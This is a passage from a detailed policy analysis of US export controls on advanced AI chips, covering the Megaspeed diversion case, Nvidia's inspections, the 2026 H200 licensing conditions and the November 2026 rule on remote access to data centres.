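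The tenth flag is more informative. Based on Nvidia's power ratings for its eight-chip machines, 136,000 chips, half of them Blackwells, would need roughly 200 megawatts, about 20 times the level at which BIS advises extra scrutiny. Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed's imports exceeded the data-centre capacity it had declared. Some of the hardware could have been waiting for space, but a seller that kept a running total of its deliveries would have had good reason to ask about the gap before making the next one.

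The evidence on the eighth flag is thinner. The Straits Times saw no signs of activity when it visited Megaspeed's office in October 2025. This proves little, because the company's machines are abroad and the flag mainly concerns buyers that give a law firm's or shipping company's address as the place of use. On the fourth flag, a Chinese company with Megaspeed's branding advertised jobs near the Shanghai site for work on restricted Nvidia chips, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's investigation.

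No single red flag would have required Nvidia to refuse the customer. But Megaspeed was a new company with Chinese origins, almost no capital and evidently more chips than it could run, and that combination called for much better answers than a signed form. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official in the Biden administration, said in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* that it was hard to justify taking the risk.

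### What Nvidia's visits found

Nvidia says it checked where the chips were. According to Hindustan Times, Nvidia staff visited 12 data centres in three Southeast Asian countries, belonging to eight operators, and sent the inventories to BIS. In mid-November 2025 the company told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be.

Bloomberg then compared Nvidia's figures with trade records and found that Nvidia had reported 50,000 too few chips to the government, more than a third of Megaspeed's known imports. Nvidia replied in December that it had since checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but it would not say how many chips it had counted. Two of the eight operators said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia's explanation may be true, in which case the missing chips were not smuggled. But its first inventory, which it had presented as complete, had missed them.

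Megaspeed has since claimed that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of violations, according to NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*. BIS later blacklisted the company, which makes that account hard to accept in full.

Critics also object to Nvidia leaving inspections to local sales staff, a practice described in the New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times. The investigation also reported that Nvidia has about three dozen trade compliance employees among its 42,000 staff. The Taiwanese indictment describes how this arrangement can fail. Inspectors visited Flying Tiger's proposed site in September 2025 and found that it lacked the racks, power and bandwidth for 130 servers. The firm had a price quotation for the space instead of a lease. The indictment alleges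 that an Nvidia sales manager still emailed headquarters that the inspection was complete, and that a Super Micro sales manager had coached the buyer on how to pass.

Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia itself of wrongdoing. The company says in The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* that its employees have "every incentive" to ensure compliance. That is doubtful for a salesperson whose targets depend on the order. Nvidia's compliance staff, who are not paid to close sales, would be a better choice to check customers' sites, though three dozen people could visit only a small part of them. In late November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would appoint a chief compliance officer and require some data centres abroad to use its location-tracking tool.

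### What company registers can reveal

Nvidia told The New York Times that Megaspeed was wholly owned by a company based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. The Singapore register is consistent with this, but it also shows Megaspeed's former name, its 2023 changes of owner and the date Swiftdata was created. From these records, a seller could have seen that the customer had recently left a Chinese group.

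A search of Chinese records would also have shown that 7Road bought a subsidiary from Alice Huang in 2019, so she had done business with the group years before her company took over Megaspeed. In February 2024 that subsidiary acquired 16.7 per cent of Shanghai Kezhan, the company that later disclosed restricted chips at the Shanghai site. These links would have justified asking whether 7Road kept any influence after the 2023 sale, though they don't make the sale a sham, since people often sell companies to someone they know.

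Registers are much weaker evidence of control. Alice Huang was a director only from March to November 2023, yet Singapore's home affairs ministry says she was Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and a key controller when police opened their investigation in 2025. The British Virgin Islands does not publish its companies' shareholders. Singapore keeps a register of the people who really control each company, but only public authorities can search it. A seller must ask the customer for this information and then judge whether the answer is true.

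Megaspeed's American and Australian affiliates both named Kai Kang as their only officer, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Hires US Law Firm to Audit GPUs*, which carries reporting by Reuters. He was also a director of its Malaysian, Indonesian and Thai units. Reporters who visited his listed home address found a newsagent's shop in a small Australian town, where a woman who said she was his mother told them that he lived in Shanghai. A visit like this costs almost nothing compared with a multimillion-dollar order, but it would not show whether Kang made decisions or only lent his name.

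### After the sale

Megaspeed changed owners twice in 2023, so even a thorough check done that summer was out of date by November. *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (Free Malaysia Today, April 2026) reported that Bridge Data Centres had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian site and given the space to another cloud company. A tenant that loses its space has to move its servers, sell them or leave them with the next tenant. Sending them abroad is a re-export, and handing them over is an in-country transfer. A certificate signed before delivery would show neither.

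Sales contracts can cover some of this. A seller can require notice of any change in owner, site or use, and can require a count of the chips already delivered before it ships more. It should check that count against its partners' delivery records, since a customer reporting its own stock could leave out chips it has sold. These terms are useful mainly while the customer wants more chips.

The Shanghai rack shows how hard it is to trace a server's route afterwards. Bloomberg entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built it. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it or when. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to take an inventory of its chips, which can establish what the company still holds, but finding out what has left will require its suppliers' delivery records.

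## Licensed H200 sales to China: conditions on each shipment

In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H200, which it had previously expected to refuse, and it attached conditions to every shipment. Licensing lets the government ask questions while the seller still has the chips, whereas an investigator who finds restricted chips in Shanghai has to trace them back through suppliers who may not want to help. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped H200 sales to China.

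### What the rule allows

Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, only just qualifies, so BIS probably set the limits with that chip in mind. The model must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which excludes new versions designed only for China.

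The change covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny licences to send the same chip to China from Taiwan or Singapore, transfer it within China, or sell it to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. A Chinese cloud company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Beijing than in Johor, Malaysia.

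### American supply and the 50 per cent cap

The exporter must certify that a Chinese order will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips, and will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users. The House Select Committee on China (2026) welcomed the certificate in a letter to the Commerce secretary. BIS can check for delays by asking American customers whether their deliveries slipped. The foundry capacity claim is much harder to check because it depends on what TSMC would have made instead.

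Total exports of the chip to China and Macau since it first went on sale, measured in TPP, are also capped at half of what users in the United States have received.

Suppose a company has shipped 800,000 chips to American users, each with a TPP of 15,800, for a total of 12.64 billion. The ceiling for China is half that, 6.32 billion, or 400,000 chips. If the company has already shipped 250,000 there, it can apply to send another 150,000. Each further 100,000 chips shipped to American users raises the ceiling by 50,000. Because both totals cover the same model, counting chips gives the same answer as adding up TPP.

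The cap allows China at most half as many chips as the United States, so American users have at least two-thirds of the two countries' combined total. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the cap less strictly, as reserving at least half the supply for the American market. The count goes back to the model's launch, so an older chip with years of American sales has a generous allowance. The American total is partly an estimate, since Nvidia infers where many of its chips end up.

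### Through the United States and out again

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but under the rule every shipment to China must first go to the United States for testing by an independent laboratory. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, no Chinese parent and no stake in the deal beyond its fee. It picks a sample from each batch and confirms that the chips' processing power, memory and connections do not exceed the figures in the licence application. The exporter must send the laboratory's certificate to BIS before the chips leave.

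Testing should stop an exporter from passing off a faster chip as an H200, but it provides no information about the customer. The exporter also chooses and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory has the same conflict of interest as a private auditor. BIS's one strong sanction is to disqualify a laboratory, which it can do at any time. Exporters that use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

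The 25 per cent tariff gives the government a second reason to route the chips through the United States. President Trump had promised the country a quarter of the value of these sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government collects the money when the chips are imported. According to Morgan Lewis, the tariff covers chips in the same performance range as the licensing rule, with exemptions for American data centres, research, start-ups and repairs. It therefore falls mainly on chips passing through the country.

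A licensed H200 leaves many more records than a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. The importer declares the chips and pays duty on them, the laboratory certifies them, BIS holds an application naming the buyer, and the exporter files a declaration with the licence number. Officials can compare the quantities in these records. If 10,000 chips were imported for China and 9,000 were exported, the importer has to explain where the other 1,000 are.

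The rule does not require anyone to record serial numbers, so the documents track quantities rather than particular chips. The laboratory would be a convenient place to record the serial numbers. The rule also covers only exporters who apply for a license, so it misses anyone who buys chips inside the United States under a false story, as Hsu did in Texas.

### What rests on the buyer's word

The remaining conditions concern the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. It must also describe to BIS the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and site security. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

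| Condition | What BIS can check before shipment | What remains a promise |
|---|---|---|
| American supply and the cap | Sales and order records | That later American orders will not suffer |
| Chip performance | Laboratory results for a sample | Nothing |
| Barred users and uses | The named parties, against lists and company registers | That no barred user gets the chips later, or rents them |
| Customer screening | A written description | That the buyer follows it |
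| Rental over the network | A list of intended customers | That nobody else gets access |
| Trained models | Nothing, as they do not exist yet | That the buyer will not pass them to undisclosed users |
| Physical security | A description of the site | That the site matches it and the chips stay there |

The condition on trained models extends furthest beyond the hardware. A cloud company that receives the chips may not share model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) trained on them with any user not listed in the licence unless BIS agrees. Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, publish the weights of some models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would forbid a cloud company from doing this with any model it trained on licensed H200s. To enforce it, BIS would have to know which chips in which building had trained a given model, and nobody can yet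 determine that from outside.

In the rule, BIS promises to confirm the exporter's certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate". But it sets no schedule for visits, which would need Beijing's consent, and does not require a later inventory. Individual licences may contain stricter terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks read the first licence in March 2026 but could not disclose its contents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026).

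The bar on Entity List companies also depends on how complete the list is. Warren wrote in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that BIS had added nobody since October 2025 and had reportedly declined to list more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. As part of a trade truce with China, BIS had also suspended its "Affiliates Rule", which extended the restrictions to companies that listed firms own.

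### Approved, shipped and delivered

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that are normally confidential. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Commerce Department approved 879,868 chips on 21 applications, an average of about 42,000 each, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). Under the cap, BIS could have approved all 3.4 million only if American users had received at least 6.8 million of the two models, or if some applications had covered the same chips twice.

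Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes to have links with the Chinese military, and together they account for 31 per cent of the total. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), the former official Chris McGuire called that share "astonishing". The Pentagon's list is separate from BIS's, and a company on it is not automatically a "military end user" under the January rule. The approvals can therefore be lawful, but BIS has to rely on a large conglomerate to prevent its military customers from using particular chips.

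Nvidia had hoped to send 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips to China by mid-February 2026, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Outlook India reports that none had been delivered by May, although about ten companies had clearance. It also reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* attributes the delay to Beijing, which did not let Chinese companies buy the chips during the first months of the year.

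Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. Hsu paid roughly $22,500 a chip in Texas, and smuggled chips have sold for $37,000. At prices in that range, the quarter's sales would be between 65,000 and 107,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number approved by May.

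Nvidia's sales figure is hard to reconcile with a Reuters report published by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, in which two unnamed sources said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. If the sales figure covered that many chips, each would have cost only $4,000. The sources may have exaggerated, or the stock may include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sold or that came by other routes. The same report says several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, which fits the sales figure much better. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so any licensed chips stored there have already been exported, and moving them to a buyer not named in the licence would need fresh approval. BIS has an officer in the city, and counting the chips in the warehouses would resolve most of the discrepancy if the authorities allowed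 it.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecasts. She gave no reason. AMD made no similar announcement. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act in the annual defence bill. The act would bar sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

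### The empty offices

One of the companies BIS approved was New Matrix, founded in mid-2025. New York Times reporters visited its registered address, in an industrial park in north-west Beijing, and found a bare shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The property managers had no record of the company, according to the reporters' article, which The Business Times carried as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). When BIS approved it, New Matrix was registered at a compound that thousands of other firms also used as a paper address.

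Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts who studied the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms linked to Wise Road. The reporters had found another empty office in September, at the address of Maginfra, which analysts believe is an offshoot of the blacklisted server maker Inspur. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called New Matrix and Maginfra "fake companies".

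Neither seems to have been the final buyer, as BIS apparently cleared both to assemble the chips into servers for other customers. This makes the problem worse, because an assembler adds another handover inside China, where American officials can see least. New Matrix's empty office does not prove that it is a front, since a young company may rent an office before it is ready to use it. But a company that builds servers needs a workshop, and BIS ought to know where it is.

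New Matrix also raised at least two of the red flags that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published for sellers in May 2025. It had bought no advanced chips before October 2022, because it did not yet exist, and it had almost no online presence. A pre-licence check would have been the obvious response, but BIS rarely conducts them. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025, more than in most years, but only 54 took place before shipment.

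Kessler defended the policy in a January press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, saying it allowed sales "under controlled conditions". The main advantage for verification is that a licensed sale begins with a named buyer and a seller that can withhold the next delivery. A legal supply might also weaken the smugglers' market, though it had not done so by the autumn. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than six million yuan ($900,000) at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. At that price, a licensed buyer could make a large profit by reselling.

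Licensed sales also make smuggled chips harder to recognise, because an H200 in Shenzhen is no longer strong evidence of a violation. Investigators have to find out whether that particular chip came in under a licence, which they can do only if someone recorded its serial number with the licence. CNA's sources say small quantities of H200s had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House, told The New York Times she doubted that either Nvidia or the Commerce Department was doing enough to ensure buyers kept to the terms.

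### What licensing costs other exporters

The officials who review H200 applications also handle applications for machine tools, firearms and aircraft parts. BIS expected the January rule to add only about 100 applications a year to the 30,500 it processed in 2025. The harder task is checking a Chinese buyer's owners, customers and data centres, because that requires staff who know the industry, and BIS has been losing them.

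Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026, found that BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19 per cent of its staff. At least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licences had left. Several people said Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, though his predecessors rarely looked at individual applications. Someone familiar with the bureau's work denied that closer control had caused a backlog and blamed a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 per cent fall in applications.

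BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 38 in fiscal year 2023. BIS's own report puts the 2024 average at 60 days, so nearly all of the increase came before the departures and before Kessler arrived, though Warren's letter treats it as a failure of the current leadership. The average is a poor guide to the backlog because it covers only applications that BIS has finished processing.

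Surveys of exporters suggest that long licensing delays are common. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), some companies reported applications pending for one to two years, and 56 per cent said comparable ones used to take one to three months. By law BIS must decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days. In the same survey, 30 per cent thought BIS largely or moderately kept to its own procedures and deadlines, and 47 per cent said so of the other agencies involved. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the think tank CSIS, also found waits far above the official average, in a sample weighted towards semiconductor exports. Companies with stalled applications have the most reason to answer such surveys, so the results probably overstate the typical delay.

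The delays also affect sales to countries other than China. The Semiconductor Industry Association calculated that its members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Bloomberg's source replied that chips for allies need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the customer is on a blacklist, so these were not routine sales. BIS approved 85 per cent of all applications in fiscal year 2023, so for most exporters a longer wait does not change the decision, but a foreign customer may have bought from someone else in the meantime.

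BIS received a 23 per cent budget increase for fiscal year 2026, but most of the new money is for enforcement agents, not the office that reviews licences. Since November 2026 that office has also had to handle applications to send advanced chips to several countries in Southeast Asia.

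## The November 2026 rule: data centres must identify their customers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could usually rent them from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. On 19 November, a new BIS regulation came into force that restricts large rentals of this kind by controlling chip shipments to data centres. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know that it gives, or will give, Chinese companies more than a fixed amount of computing power. To show that they do not know this, they have to find out who the data centre's customers are. The regulation is an "interim final rule", which has full legal force while the agency collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

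### The worldwide rule that never took hold

BIS had tried a much broader rule in the last week of the Biden administration. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended licensing of advanced chips worldwide and added a control on the weights of the most capable unpublished models. The law firm Miller Chevalier (2026) describes its three tiers of countries. The closest allies were exempt, applications for most other countries would normally succeed, and applications for countries such as China would normally fail. Each middle-tier country also had a ceiling equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s over three years. A customer could buy up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

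Large data centres could avoid the ceilings by becoming "validated end users", under a programme that BIS had opened in September 2024. BIS vetted each operator before it received any chips. The operator had to give details of its owners, customers and security, and agree to on-site reviews by American officials and to regular reports. Companies from the United States and its closest allies could obtain one authorisation for sites almost anywhere, while others had to apply for a particular country.

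The 2025 rule had already addressed the rental problem. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, the certificate it required for some shipments also covered computing sold as a service. For shipments above 253,000,000 TPP, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s, the certificate had to reach BIS before the chips left.

Chip makers objected to quotas on sales to friendly countries, and Nvidia argued that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Poland and Switzerland were among the American partners in the middle tier, and the European Commission complained that the rule treated some EU members worse than others. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply in full, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most foreign data centres then needed no licence, so they had little reason to volunteer for vetting. An article in the National Law Review (2025) pointed out that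 BIS had dropped the rule before it had a replacement.

The November 2026 rule formally deletes the tiers, the ceilings and the data-centre programme. In most of the world, it leaves companies to vet the operators they sell to.

### Where the limit falls

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) concerns tenants that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. Lawyers disagree on how many there are. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24.

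The rule covers data centres in any foreign country, including close allies. But as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, chips in the United States have not been exported, so the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia.

The limit is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips that these tenants can use. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s without triggering the rule.

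A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and has a TPP of 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the limit. Nvidia also sells these chips in racks of 72 that work as a single machine. One such rack has a TPP of 72 × 36,000 = 2,592,000. Four racks come to 10,368,000, and a fifth breaks the limit. The National Law Review article works out the same figures for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP of each | Smallest number over the limit |
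|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

Housing 758 H100s takes 95 eight-chip servers, which draw about one megawatt at Nvidia's ratings. That is a tenth of the level at which BIS's 2025 guidance advised extra scrutiny. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low", since the 2025 rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much without a licence.

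A tenant within the limit could still train a respectable model over several months. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. These have nearly the same arithmetic power as H100s, so 757 H100s could have completed the run in about five months. That excludes all the experiments before the final run, and the leading models of 2026 need far more computing.

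TPP measures computing capacity, not the amount of computing done. So on its face, the rule permits a Chinese tenant to use 757 H100s for a year but not 758 for a weekend. Even capacity will be hard to count for cloud companies that move customers from chip to chip as demand changes.

BIS also applies a second test. An October 2023 rule requires a licence when chips are "for" a company headquartered in a restricted country, and BIS interprets this to cover a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the total computing power. If a site with 400 H100s rents 300 of them to a Chinese company, the rental comes to 4.7 million TPP, which is well under the new limit but more than half of the site's computing power. If a site with 10,000 H100s rents out 1,000, the rental is only a tenth of the total, but at 15.8 million TPP it exceeds the new limit.

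### What the seller has to find out

A seller needs a licence only if it has knowledge, in the legal sense, of the restricted use. Export rules often let a seller ship when it has seen no warning signs, but the new rule expects it to "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data centre's own customer checks. The seller must also keep a record of that information.

The data centre must establish whether persons in a restricted country own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. BIS wants to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. Megaspeed, which left a Chinese group in 2023, illustrates the concern. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that the wording may require sellers to look at control as well as ownership. Company registers reveal control much less reliably.

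If the operator cannot or will not answer, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. The seller then has to resolve the doubt or apply for a licence. BIS's red flags of May 2025 already included a cloud company that could not confirm it had no Chinese users, but only as one warning sign among eleven. The presumption is probably the rule's most useful change for verification, because an operator that wants more chips now has a strong reason to answer.

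The seller must also look beyond the operator's direct customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule reaches a tenant from an unrestricted country that trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or merely provides models to one. Read literally, the rule could cover a French AI company that rents 1,000 H100s to run a chatbot and has a Chinese car maker among its subscribers. The article does not resolve how an operator should divide the computing power between that subscriber and the chatbot's other users.

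### What changes after delivery

A seller that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that the recipient will need BIS's permission to exceed the limit later, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If an operator takes on a large Chinese tenant a year after delivery, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. The operator then needs a licence, even if it bought the machines second-hand and never dealt with an American company. But nobody outside the data centre can see the change, so the seller may learn of it only when the operator orders more chips.

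BIS adds up capacity across "linked" data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a tenant's chips between two such sites. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether an operator must also add up the capacity of separate restricted tenants. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would have 6.3 million TPP apiece and 12.7 million together. The rule refers to computing given to "companies", so a careful operator will add the tenants' capacity together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the chips that serve restricted tenants separate from the rest.

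Operators that already gave restricted tenants a "significant volume" of computing before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. BIS took an average of 62 days to decide on licence applications in 2025. At that pace, an operator that applies on 17 December would get its answer on the last day, and review could take longer because the agency's staff have never handled this kind of application. BIS also left "significant volume" undefined. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes it as reasonable to assume that the phrase includes anything above 12 million TPP.

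### Shopping recommendations and five more countries

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media use to choose what each user sees. To qualify, the tenant must use the chips only for such a system, which may not generate text, images, video or code. The seller must report to BIS the customer, the amount of computing and the checks it has made. Katten found that BIS's introduction to the rule contradicts the exemption by suggesting that operators serving these systems may continue for only 90 days before they need a licence.

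The exemption is hard to enforce. A recommender system runs on the same chips as a chatbot, and an operator that respects its tenants' privacy does not look at their programs. Unless the tenant allows some form of monitoring, the operator has only the tenant's word that a cluster rented for shopping recommendations is not also used to train a language model.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the tenants are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. It decides applications case by case, based partly on how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators.

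Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this licence, but their suppliers must report every sale to BIS by the first business day of the following month. A second National Law Review (2026) article lists the contents:

- the parties and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any other end users
- the product, its control classification and its TPP
- the quantity and date

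Serial numbers are not on the list, so these reports, like export declarations, do not identify particular chips. The exemption also applies only to the five-country licence. An American cloud company with a data centre in Johor still has to keep its Chinese tenants within the 12 million limit.

### A rental through a reseller

Suppose a data centre in Finland wants to buy more servers. One of its tenants, an Irish company, rents 350 B200s and resells all of their computing time to a start-up in Singapore whose parent company is in Shenzhen. The rental comes to 350 × 36,000 = 12,600,000 TPP, so the data centre's supplier needs a licence.

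If the Finnish operator checks only the company that signed its contract, it finds an Irish firm with Irish owners and reports this to the supplier. The check fails because it doesn't show whether the Irish firm rents the chips out again. The supplier should have asked, since Katten lists an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" among the things that can trigger the licence requirement. A supplier that ignores an obvious reseller may find it difficult to argue later that it did not know.

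If the operator does ask, the Irish firm may refuse to name its customer because it has promised confidentiality. The operator then cannot answer the supplier's question, and the presumption of knowledge stops the sale until someone resolves the matter. The check works even if nobody involved has heard of the parent in Shenzhen, but it would also stop the sale if the customer were a hospital in Cork.

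If the answer is honest, the operator learns about the start-up. It then has to ask the start-up who owns it and compare the answer with public filings. If the start-up names its parent, the operator can add up the chips and see that they exceed the limit. It can cut the rental to 333 chips, end it, or leave the supplier to apply for a licence.

The check is weakest when the customer's lie matches the paperwork. If the start-up has registered its shares in a friend's name, the filings will match its story, and the operator and supplier may both have done what BIS expects. The operator's own systems and bank account are better evidence, because they may show who pays and where the engineers log in from. The supplier does not see these records, and an inspector visiting the Finnish site would find every chip in place.

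It is also unclear whether the Irish firm itself needs a licence. WilmerHale says the requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, and a company that only resells time on someone else's chips arguably does neither. The operator can control the firm mainly through their contract. Katten advises operators to forbid resale to restricted companies and to reserve the right to audit, suspend and terminate.

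A tenant can also split its demand between operators. The parent in Shenzhen could rent 150 B200s from each of three unrelated data centres, which is 5.4 million TPP at each and 16.2 million in total. Unrelated sites are not "linked", so every operator would comply with the rule. Training one large model across three distant sites is slow because the chips constantly have to exchange data, but running finished models or separate small experiments works well. Only somebody with all three operators' tenant lists could see the total.

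### What tenants reveal, and to whom

The rule creates several limited flows of information, but it does not give BIS every foreign data centre's list of tenants, which would be the simplest way to close that gap.

| Information | Who collects it | How it can reach the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants' owners and parent companies | The operator, which passes on enough to satisfy the supplier | From the supplier's records, or in a licence application |
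| The tenants' own customers | The operator, by asking its tenants | The same ways |
| Use for recommender systems | The operator, by asking the tenant | The supplier's report to BIS |
| Chip sales to American-owned recipients in the five countries | The supplier | Monthly reports |

An operator can complete these checks without seeing a tenant's data or reading its programs, but it must know much more about the tenant's business than a landlord normally would. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists who "ultimately benefits from the computing activity" among the questions for operators. An AI company that answers honestly could disclose an unannounced product or a client that has asked for secrecy.

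The supplier may be the wrong company to learn who a data centre's tenants are. Nvidia has invested in several cloud companies, which compete with other data centres that buy its chips. A server maker might like to know which tenants are large enough to buy servers directly. Suppliers can promise to share the information only with their compliance staff, but a tenant has no contract with the supplier and would have difficulty enforcing that promise.

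Existing contracts are the most immediate obstacle. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that they may not entitle operators to the information they need, so operators may have to renegotiate with tenants, and tenants with their own customers. Until those contracts change, an operator may have to choose between breaking a confidentiality clause and losing its supply of chips.

Data-protection law is a smaller problem. Most of the information concerns companies, which the law does not protect, but a search for owners produces names, nationalities, home addresses and sometimes copies of passports. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may process personal data to meet a legal obligation only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law. An American export rule does not qualify, so the Finnish operator would have to show that its own legitimate interests outweigh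 the owners' privacy. It would also need a lawful basis for sending the data to the United States. An operator can usually comply by sending the supplier a conclusion about ownership and keeping the passports in Finland.

Chinese law may be harder to satisfy. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving foreign law-enforcement agencies data stored in China without official permission. The ban does not obviously cover answers to a Finnish data centre, but a cautious company in Shenzhen may refuse to answer if it expects the information to reach BIS. Under the American rule, that refusal counts against the sale.

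Banks have asked similar questions about their customers for decades, but they generally report suspicions to an authority in their own country, under laws their own parliament passed. Under this rule, the information can go to a commercial supplier and from there to a foreign government, even when the data centre, the reseller and the tenant are all in Europe.

An independent auditor could provide most of the same assurance less intrusively. It would examine the tenant list at the data centre and give the supplier only the total TPP used by restricted companies and a description of how it traced ownership. The names would stay with the operator unless BIS opened an investigation. The phrase "sufficient information" may allow this arrangement, and operators can ask BIS to confirm this before comments close. The audit would not catch a tenant that spreads its rentals across three data centres.

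The rule will hurt some tenants who are well within the limit. A Chinese online shop can rent 20 chips under the rule, but the data centre operator must still identify it, trace its owners and watch whether it grows. Some operators will find it cheaper to turn such customers away.

### BIS's reasons and the lawyers' objections

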